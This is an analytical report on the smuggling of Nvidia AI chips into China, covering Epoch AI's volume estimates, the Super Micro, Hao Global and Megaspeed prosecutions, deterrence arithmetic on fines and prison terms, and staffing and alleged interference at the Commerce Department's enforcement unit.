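| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 33% | 400,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch AI concedes that the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between 10 and 80 per cent.

The detected share counts chips rather than smugglers, so it doesn't measure a smuggler's chance of getting caught. It can be higher than that chance because large schemes are easier to notice. Suppose two smugglers move 100,000 chips each and 98 others move 4,000 each. If investigators uncover one large scheme and one small one, they have found 18 per cent of the chips but only 2 per cent of the smugglers.

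A detected smuggler may also go unpunished. One of the twelve cases involves a broker whom reporters know only as William, who counts as detected although prosecutors can't charge him without identifying him. In the main example, a smuggler would break even at a 45 per cent chance of later detection, so a 25 per cent chance would not deter a risk-neutral smuggler even if every detection led to the fine.

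### Counting the sellers

The resale half of the estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Sellers there can advertise openly, so researchers can count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) developed this method in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month in 2024. Epoch AI adopted both ranges. The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips a year per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass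 these sellers because the final users arrange their own imports. Including those chips raises the total to about 146,000.

The number of chips per seller is the weakest part of the calculation. The sales in news reports average about 200 chips per seller a year, which Grunewald and Fist use as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips. Their range extends much higher because reporters also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and sellers who described typical orders in the hundreds. Some sellers may have exaggerated. Middlemen also sell to one another, as they did around the Shenzhen hotel, so the same chip can be counted twice. The estimate could also be too low, because the largest smugglers may not advertise at all.

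Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies nearly 100,000 chips across all the listings. They consider these data patchy and probably unreliable, and some of the listings are likely to be fake.

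For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers because reporters had published fewer counts. The resale half of the estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two halves

Epoch AI averages the two simulations draw by draw, giving more weight to the diversion simulation. The combined median is 660,000, even though averaging the separate medians, 530,000 and 700,000, with more weight on the lower one would give less than 615,000. This happens because both simulations have a few very high results. Suppose each simulation is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million, so its median is 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results with a median of 750,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it.

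Averaging the two halves also narrows the range, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. This puts the combined lower bound of 290,000 above that of either half. But the errors are probably related, because both halves rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. A fairer lower bound would probably be below 290,000.

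### Other estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions and shows 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
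| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The three estimates are close given their ranges, but they aren't independent evidence, because Epoch AI took its seller method from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk started from their 2024 figure.

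The estimates also change a great deal with the news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number of chips. Even then, they gave only a 20 per cent chance that cloud companies were fronts for bulk purchases alongside the small sellers. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, that route was already important by 2025.

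ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including servers rented abroad. Its second estimate, based on the work Chinese AI companies do, was almost the same. The match is only weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled, because ChinaTalk's estimate for rented servers alone ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

Evidence published since April 2026 could push the estimate of diverted chips up or down. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips in Epoch AI's twelve cases, though the two counts may overlap. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If so, the rough diversion estimate falls from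 610,000 to about 435,000. The 240,000 chips don't necessarily raise the total, because a detected share of 25 per cent already allows for three-quarters of the smuggling being undetected.

Customs records provide the most independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a later analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian figures much as Fisman and Wei did for Hong Kong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, since smugglers need to deceive only the Malaysian authorities.

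The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 each. The gap for this one country would therefore equal more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Some of it may be ordinary servers, or goods whose route the two countries record differently.

The same figures suggest that customs officers rarely stop a shipment. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million (S$16.7 million), which the shipper had declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure in October.

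Together the two shipments were worth about $25 million, or 1.6 per cent of the average yearly gap of $1.6 billion. That is close to the highest detection rate smugglers could bear, which late-2025 prices implied was 1 in 75, and far below the 22.5 per cent break-even rate in the main example. Malaysia may have made other seizures, and the volume of smuggling may have changed in 2026.

### Nvidia's denials and the chips found in China

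Nvidia's Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, according to Grunewald. When B300 chips turned up in state-owned China Telecom's network, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if that is small relative to Nvidia's sales, the same chips would be a third of the computing power inside China.

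Nvidia has said publicly that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". It also had a reason to play down smuggling. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that widespread smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to the countries the chips pass through, as it did in November 2026.

Banned chips clearly reach China. The server builder Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Reporters for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) met middlemen in China and repairers who salvage parts from broken banned chips. Chinese financing documents describe the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an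 online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents, Grunewald reports.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in Chinese AI models. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because a company that rented Blackwell servers in Malaysia could leave the same traces. None of these discoveries helps much in estimating the total, since a few servers would be in Shanghai whether smugglers had moved 200,000 chips or two million.

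### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Epoch AI's central estimates imply that smuggled computing power tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only 66 per cent, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from smugglers moving from H100s to more powerful B200s.

This rise seems to fit the prediction that smugglers respond to profit, although the price gap didn't clearly widen. The H20 ban gave Chinese buyers a reason to pay more in 2025, and the B200 was more valuable to smuggle. But Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, and Chinese server prices were 1.5 times US prices in July 2025 but only 1.1 times late in the year.

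If the price ratio was 1.1 in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025, the price elasticity of the smugglers' supply would be about 1.6 counting chips and 3.6 counting computing power. If the late-2025 ratio of 1.1 is used instead, the price didn't change, so the elasticity can't be calculated. Smugglers may have been able to supply many more chips at a small markup, which would mean that supply was very elastic before the 2026 crackdown.

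Even with accurate prices, two yearly totals aren't enough to estimate how smugglers respond to price, because demand and supply both changed between the two years. Buyers wanted more chips after the H20 ban, while Nvidia was making more of them and smugglers were gaining experience. A researcher would need something that changed demand in China without affecting the supply of smuggled chips. The H20 ban comes close, but it coincided with the arrival of the B200.

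Part of the increase also comes from the models' assumptions. For the months of the H20 ban, Epoch AI raised the maximum it assumed one seller could move in a year from 12,000 to 40,000 chips, to allow for businesses as large as Gate of the Era. ChinaTalk also adjusted its 2025 model for the ban and the more powerful chips. Any estimate of the ban's effect based on these totals would therefore partly reflect those assumptions.

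Epoch AI divided its 2024 figure among quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier, so the quarterly pattern reflects factory output rather than observed smuggling. The ranges for the two years overlap, and the true ratio between their totals could be well above or below three.

None of these estimates covers 2026, when Chinese prices rose fastest. Customs records may be the best way to extend them, because China and Malaysia record trade every month and researchers could compare the gap between their figures with monthly server prices. Changing demand would still be a problem, and smugglers who learned of the method could switch routes or start lying to Chinese customs too.

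## The Supermicro case and the penalties smugglers face

One prosecution accounts for about half of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, the Californian server builder, and one of them has since pleaded guilty. Court papers from this and smaller American cases include sums of money, dates and maximum sentences, which allow a rough comparison of what smugglers stood to gain and lose.

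### The charges

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

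Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is roughly $170 million a week.

The size of the orders worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put holds on shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got around these checks. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using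 a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. By then the servers shipped in the spring had been gone for about seven months.

Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. Super Micro cut its ties with them, and its independent directors began an investigation. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had broken export controls before.

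### One guilty plea and a trial in 2027

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Sun could become a witness, however. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer said that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang is still a fugitive.

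On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he financed servers for the Singapore company Megaspeed and its customers in China. In February 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If so, the hold shifted the trade to another channel, as tighter inspections did with imports in the Philippines.

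The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment cited in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors brought charges 29 months later, ten months after the $510 million worth of servers shipped. Liaw will face a jury almost three and a half years after the scheme began. At the 15 per cent discount rate used earlier, a penalty that far off counts for about 62 per cent of its face value. The delay probably mattered more by giving the scheme time to grow than by discounting the penalty. The $510 million worth of servers shipped about 18 months in, so an arrest in the first year might have kept them out of China.

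### The smaller American cases

The other prosecutions involve smaller companies, most of them in the United States. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, the table gives allegations.

| Case | Period | Scale | Charges made public | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 to July 2025 | Not stated | August 2025 | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100s; $3.89m received from China | November 2025 | Four people charged |
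| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160m of H100s and H200s, including attempts | December 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | A $170m order that failed | March 2026 | Three people charged |
| Earthmade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300m of servers | October 2026 | Owner arrested |

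Hao Global is the best-established case because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty. They did so on 10 October 2025, five months after the last shipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that they had received more than $50 million from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and labelled them as "adapter modules", among other things.

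The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 and let him stay free on bond until then. He faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export violations, and had agreed to cooperate in return for a possible reduction in his sentence, Covering Katy News reported. Prosecutors announced the case on the day President Trump approved sales of the H200, a chip Hsu had admitted smuggling, The Wire China noted.

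Janford Realtor used the name of an estate agency in Tampa. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. At about $27,500 each, the H200s were worth $1.4 million, more than a third of the money the group had received from China.

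Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, was able to trade for much longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026, at least 21 months after the alleged smuggling ended. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. He faces charges of violating export controls, smuggling and money laundering.

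ALX Solutions operated for even longer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its two operators founded it shortly after BIS began to require licences for the chips and exported chips without licences for almost three years. In January 2026 a Chinese national in Southern California, apparently one of the two, pleaded guilty to conspiracy over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

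Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English face prison over orders that may have earned them nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses them of trying to send chips to China through Thailand. Gerut reports that in October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 needed a licence. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete references to Chinese buyers from a draft message, then assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the messages are genuine, the men knew the trade was illegal but thought the risk was small.

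### Penalties on paper

The 20-year maximum for a wilful export violation applies to each count, and prosecutors usually add other charges. The three men charged in March also face up to five years for conspiring to smuggle goods and five for conspiring to defraud the United States. The total would be 30 years if a judge imposed every maximum consecutively, but judges rarely do, and defendants who cooperate can expect shorter sentences.

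BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is the greater figure for any transaction above about $187,000, which includes the sale of almost any modern server. For a $500,000 server, the limit is $1 million, which is the penalty in the main example.

This limit rises with the price of the goods but not necessarily with the smuggler's profit. An American reseller's transaction is its sale to the pass-through company at close to the US price, while the seller in Shenzhen charges far more. A criminal court can also set a fine at twice the gross gain from an offence, as it could for Hao Global. The table shows the chance of later detection at which a smuggler would break even under each rule, after buying a server for $550,000 and spending $50,000 on the route.

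| Sale price in China | Profit | Fine of twice the purchase price | Fine of twice the sale price | Fine of twice the gross gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $400,000 | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| $1.5 million | $900,000 | 82% | 30% | 47% |
| $3 million | $2.4 million | no deterrence | 40% | 49% |

At the April 2026 price of $1 million, a fine based on the US price could deter a smuggler who thought he had a 36 per cent chance of paying it. At $3 million, he would still make $1.3 million after paying the fine in full. A fine of about twice the smuggler's gain rises with the price gap. If the court also confiscates the gain, he breaks even when his chance of being punished is about one in three.

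### The companies that paid

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The fine was the civil maximum, twice the value of the goods. At that rate, a manufacturer that makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of such sales breaks even if BIS catches and fines 15 per cent of them.

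Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million to BIS, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university. The US government believes the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions.

By Gerut's count, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the smuggling of semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than four-fifths of that, and neither case concerned AI accelerators. Both companies have offices, customers and bank accounts in the United States, so they had to pay. Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the US attorney for southern Texas, so it could have paid little in fines.

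### What the participants earned and risked

Prosecutors have published how much money or hardware moved, but not what each person kept. Smuggled servers sold for 10 to 50 per cent above the US price in 2024 and 2025, so the table roughly estimates each person's share by applying both markups to the amount moved and dividing by the number of people charged. It leaves out the cost of the route. For Super Micro, it counts only the $510 million worth of servers and the three original defendants.

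| Case | Amount used | Markup of 10% to 50% | Per person charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510m of servers | $51m–255m | $17m–85m |
| Earthmade Computer | $300m of servers | $30m–150m | $30m–150m |
| Hao Global | $50m received | $4.5m–17m | $1.5m–5.6m |
| Janford Realtor | $3.9m received | $0.35m–1.3m | $90,000–320,000 |

These estimates don't show what any defendant made, because people whom prosecutors haven't charged must have taken much of the money, especially in the two largest cases, and Liaw and Chang may have gained only credit for sales. But the maximum prison terms differ far less than the sums do. If each of the four people in the Janford case spent one year in prison, and valued that year at the $500,000 used earlier, their combined loss of $2 million would exceed the highest estimate of their markup. If all three Super Micro defendants served 30 years, their combined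 loss at that rate would be $45 million, which is below the lowest estimate of the markup in their case. A wealthy executive would probably value a year of freedom at much more than $500,000. For their combined loss to match a markup of $255 million, the three would each have to value a year at about $2.8 million.

Liaw was a board member in his seventies, and his case, if the allegations are true, also weakens the argument that an executive with a career and a reputation has too much to lose to smuggle. According to Inquisitr, prosecutors quote a July 2025 text in which he urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "catch up the early market share". He seems to have been focused on sales, and he may have thought the risk was small because the paperwork named someone else as the buyer.

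### Participants beyond American reach

The Chinese customers faced almost no personal risk. The March indictment charged no executive of Company-1, and in the Earthmade case prosecutors have announced charges only against Lui, not against the companies in Malaysia that paid him. Shao is believed to be in China and Chang is a Taiwanese citizen, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. Risk therefore fell mainly on people who lived in the United States or travelled there. Agents were able to arrest Sun, also a Taiwanese citizen, because he was in California.

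Chang still lost his job, and neither he nor Shao, both fugitives, can safely travel to a country that would hand him over. But a financier who never leaves China has little to fear apart from losing the servers. If he buys a server for $550,000, spends $50,000 on the route and sells it for $1 million, he breaks even when the authorities intercept 40 per cent of his shipments. If he sells it for $3 million, he breaks even when they intercept 80 per cent.

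Other governments can prosecute some of the people American agents can't arrest. Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the machines. Fraud charges let a court punish lying to a supplier without enforcing American export rules. In November 2026 a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers while Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At $500,000 each, those servers would be worth about $460 million, nearly as much as the shipments in the Super Micro indictment.

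The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered 21 bills in a single session in April 2026, and Gerut counts eight more on advanced AI and export controls. Of the two she names, the Chip Security Act is mainly about checking where chips are, and the Safe Chips Act would limit the government's freedom to relax the controls, so neither centres on heavier punishment. A longer maximum sentence would do nothing to deter those who stay in China. Tying the civil fine to the price in China would have more effect, but only on sellers with assets that an American court can seize.

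## The Commerce Department's investigators and the Megaspeed case

Penalties deter smuggling only if investigators build cases, and a small unit inside BIS does most of this work for export controls. How strongly the controls are enforced depends on how many people the unit has and whether they can finish their cases. BIS says it has too few people. Some of its former colleagues in the Commerce Department say interference from above also stalled cases.

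### Budget, staff and caseload

BIS's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025 and $235 million in fiscal 2026, and the president asked Congress for $450 million for 2027. Investigators get only part of this, because BIS also decides on export licences and studies whether imports such as steel threaten national security, which gives the president a legal basis for tariffs. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by TTNews, reports that this other work grew while staff left.

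Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that most of the extra money would go to enforcement (*FY27 BIS Budget*).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS as a whole | $235m | $450m | 91% |
| Enforcement unit | $122m | $301m | 147% |
| Positions in the unit | 299 | 669 | 124% |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 | 160% |

The unit's agents, who are only part of its staff, have an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. An agent who works 2,000 hours a year and divides them equally can spend about 44 hours on each case or lead, roughly one working week. A week isn't enough to investigate a scheme with false leases and staged audits in several countries, so agents presumably concentrate on a few cases and leave most of the others waiting. If the number of agents grew as fast as the unit and the workload stayed the same, each would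 have about 12 cases and 8 or 9 leads. The workload would probably grow too, since 40 more officials abroad would send back more leads.

The 25 officials now abroad deal with every controlled product, from machine tools to software. BIS has also struggled to fill posts and keep staff. In the summer of 2025 Reuters reported that the bureau hadn't filled vacancies for export control officers in China and that the acting director of its Office of Export Enforcement was leaving. Another senior official left that December after 28 years at BIS. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about a fifth of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She didn't have a separate figure for BIS and asked for one.

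At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Super Micro case, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 amounts to $8.6 billion of smuggled computing power. That is 45 times BIS's entire budget that year, and even the bottom of the estimate's range is 18 times as much. The enforcement unit's whole budget for 2026 would buy about 40 B300 servers at the $3 million each that sellers in Shenzhen were asking in December. These ratios suggest that the unit could grow a good deal before its cost became large relative to the trade. They can't be used to determine how large the budget ought to be, because a single agent can stop a scheme worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

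### Investigations that stalled

In November 2026, former Commerce Department officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling under Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). CBS News published a more specific account in December, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

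The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in a joint statement on 16 November, saying that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The six investigations are probably the Super Micro case and the five smaller ones, in which prosecutors had announced charges against 16 people by then.

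Both accounts could be true, since investigators could have completed six cases while dozens of others stalled. Prosecutors have usually brought charges months or years after the shipments, so a case that stalled in 2025 might otherwise have led to charges in 2026 or 2027, and outsiders can't count charges that were never brought. The main weakness of the officials' account is that it comes from people who have left and may have grievances. The FBI may also have saved some of the cases passed to it, though a new team would have needed time to learn the evidence.

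The Atlantic reported in November that the department had assigned BIS agents to Lutnick's security detail after some of his regular guards quit, according to Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026). The department confirmed the temporary assignments and said there had been credible threats, according to International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026). Smith's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the department was asking Congress for more agents at the same time. Credible threats would justify giving a cabinet member guards, but at the average caseload, each agent moved to guard duty leaves colleagues who already have 45 cases and leads each with another 45 to cover.

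BIS also stopped adding names to the Entity List for a while, though this is one of its cheapest tools. Smugglers can get around the list by using shell companies unless BIS keeps adding names. It added 465 in 2023. Warren wrote that it had added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, and cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. The fall from 465 to none looks more like a decision than the result of a staff shortage.

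### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, belonged to a Chinese gaming group until 2023. That November its new owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company, and four days later Nvidia made it an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them Blackwell chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, or roughly 800 times that cash balance. Bloomberg did not learn where the money for the chips came from.

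Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's data centres. The 50,000 they couldn't find would be worth $1.7 billion at about $34,000 a chip, the average price of Megaspeed's imports. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in December 2025 that its inspections had accounted for every chip, even if the company has since located nearly all of them.

A gap between the number of chips imported and the number in use can have an innocent explanation. US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton. Boxed chips may be waiting for a building with enough electricity, or they may be waiting to be flown elsewhere. An inspector can't tell which from one visit and would have to return to see whether the chips had moved.

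Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, but this alone did not prove a crime, because the rules at the time generally allowed cloud companies that weren't Chinese-owned to rent chips to Chinese customers. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* noted that such service can be unlawful if the operator is acting for a Chinese company. It also found that Megaspeed had bought most of an early batch, worth nearly $2 billion, from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions. Investigators therefore had to establish who controlled Megaspeed or show that chips had been physically shipped to China, and the evidence for either was mostly in Asia.

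Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, told the Senate that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion in Malaysia but had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

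Prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao on 8 December. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, called it the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed had helped to smuggle chips. The allegation is unproven, and a charge against one financier doesn't establish what happened to the 50,000 chips.

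### From suspicion to a charge

Commerce had already opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. Singapore's police and customs began theirs in February 2025, the same month Super Micro's compliance staff put their hold on the company. Malaysian police followed in April, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American and Singaporean officials also visited Megaspeed that June and interviewed its then chief executive, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026), an AI-written article on the joint statement.

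By the middle of 2025, three governments and two suppliers suspected Megaspeed. This fits the idea that large schemes are easier to notice than small ones. A company that imports billions of dollars' worth of servers leaves customs records, which journalists later used. But prosecutors did not announce a charge connected with Megaspeed until about two years after Commerce opened its investigation. A smuggler on this scale may be almost certain to be noticed but still unlikely to be punished.

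One reason for the delay was the transfer of the case. Commerce's investigation halted suddenly late in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the investigators to ask about the case and said that Kessler had given him permission. Agents often speak to companies during an investigation, but some officials thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the evidence. The department quickly handed the investigation to the Justice Department, partly to protect the case. The joint statement confirms the transfer and criticizes inaccurate reporting, without specifying which reports.

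The episode also exposes a weakness in how BIS gathers evidence. Its investigators needed Nvidia's records to trace the chips, but Nvidia had sold the suspect billions of dollars' worth of hardware and stood to lose from stricter rules if the suspicions proved true. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off within about a month of the request, though outsiders can't tell whether the request prompted the decision.

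In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they barred her from returning to Singapore.

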